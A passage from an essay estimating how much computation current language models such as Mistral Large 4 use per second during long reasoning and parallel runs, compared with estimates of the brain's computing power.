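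Marcus thinks much of the recent progress came from tools, such as programs that run and check code, rather than from larger networks. He may be right, but this hardly supports the claim that general intelligence requires as much computing power as the brain has. Most such tools need only a tiny fraction of the computation that the network itself performs, so combining a modest network with good tools would be another way to do without a brain's computing power.

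Long reasoning is a more serious problem for the 1 per cent figure, because a model working through a long task reads a great deal as well as writing. Writing for longer increases the total computation but not the rate. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives an average of 20 minutes for Mistral Large 4 to complete one of its test tasks at the high reasoning setting. At 100 tokens a second, the model would write 120,000 tokens in that time, using about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, which a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in 12 seconds. Reading could add much more. Each task cost $2.06 on average, and Mistral charges 70 cents for a million tokens of new input. If the whole sum went on reading, the model processed about 3 million tokens, using 3 × 10^17 FLOP. Over 20 minutes, that is 2.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about a quarter of Carlsmith's figure and more than twice Moravec's. The real rate must be lower, since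 some of the money paid for writing, but it could be well above 1 per cent.

Running copies in parallel could raise the rate past B. About a hundred copies of Mistral Large 4, each writing 100 tokens a second, together use 10^15 FLOP/s, and companies can run far more copies than that. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. When a hundred copies try a problem and a program picks the best answer, the whole group has solved it. People also work in groups, so it would be unfair to compare the group's computation with one person's without also comparing its abilities with one person's. A clean test would hold the entire system, including every copy and everything it reads, to a fixed rate below B while it learned many unfamiliar tasks. Researchers could run that test on Mistral Large 4 today, but only OpenAI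 could run it on Astra.
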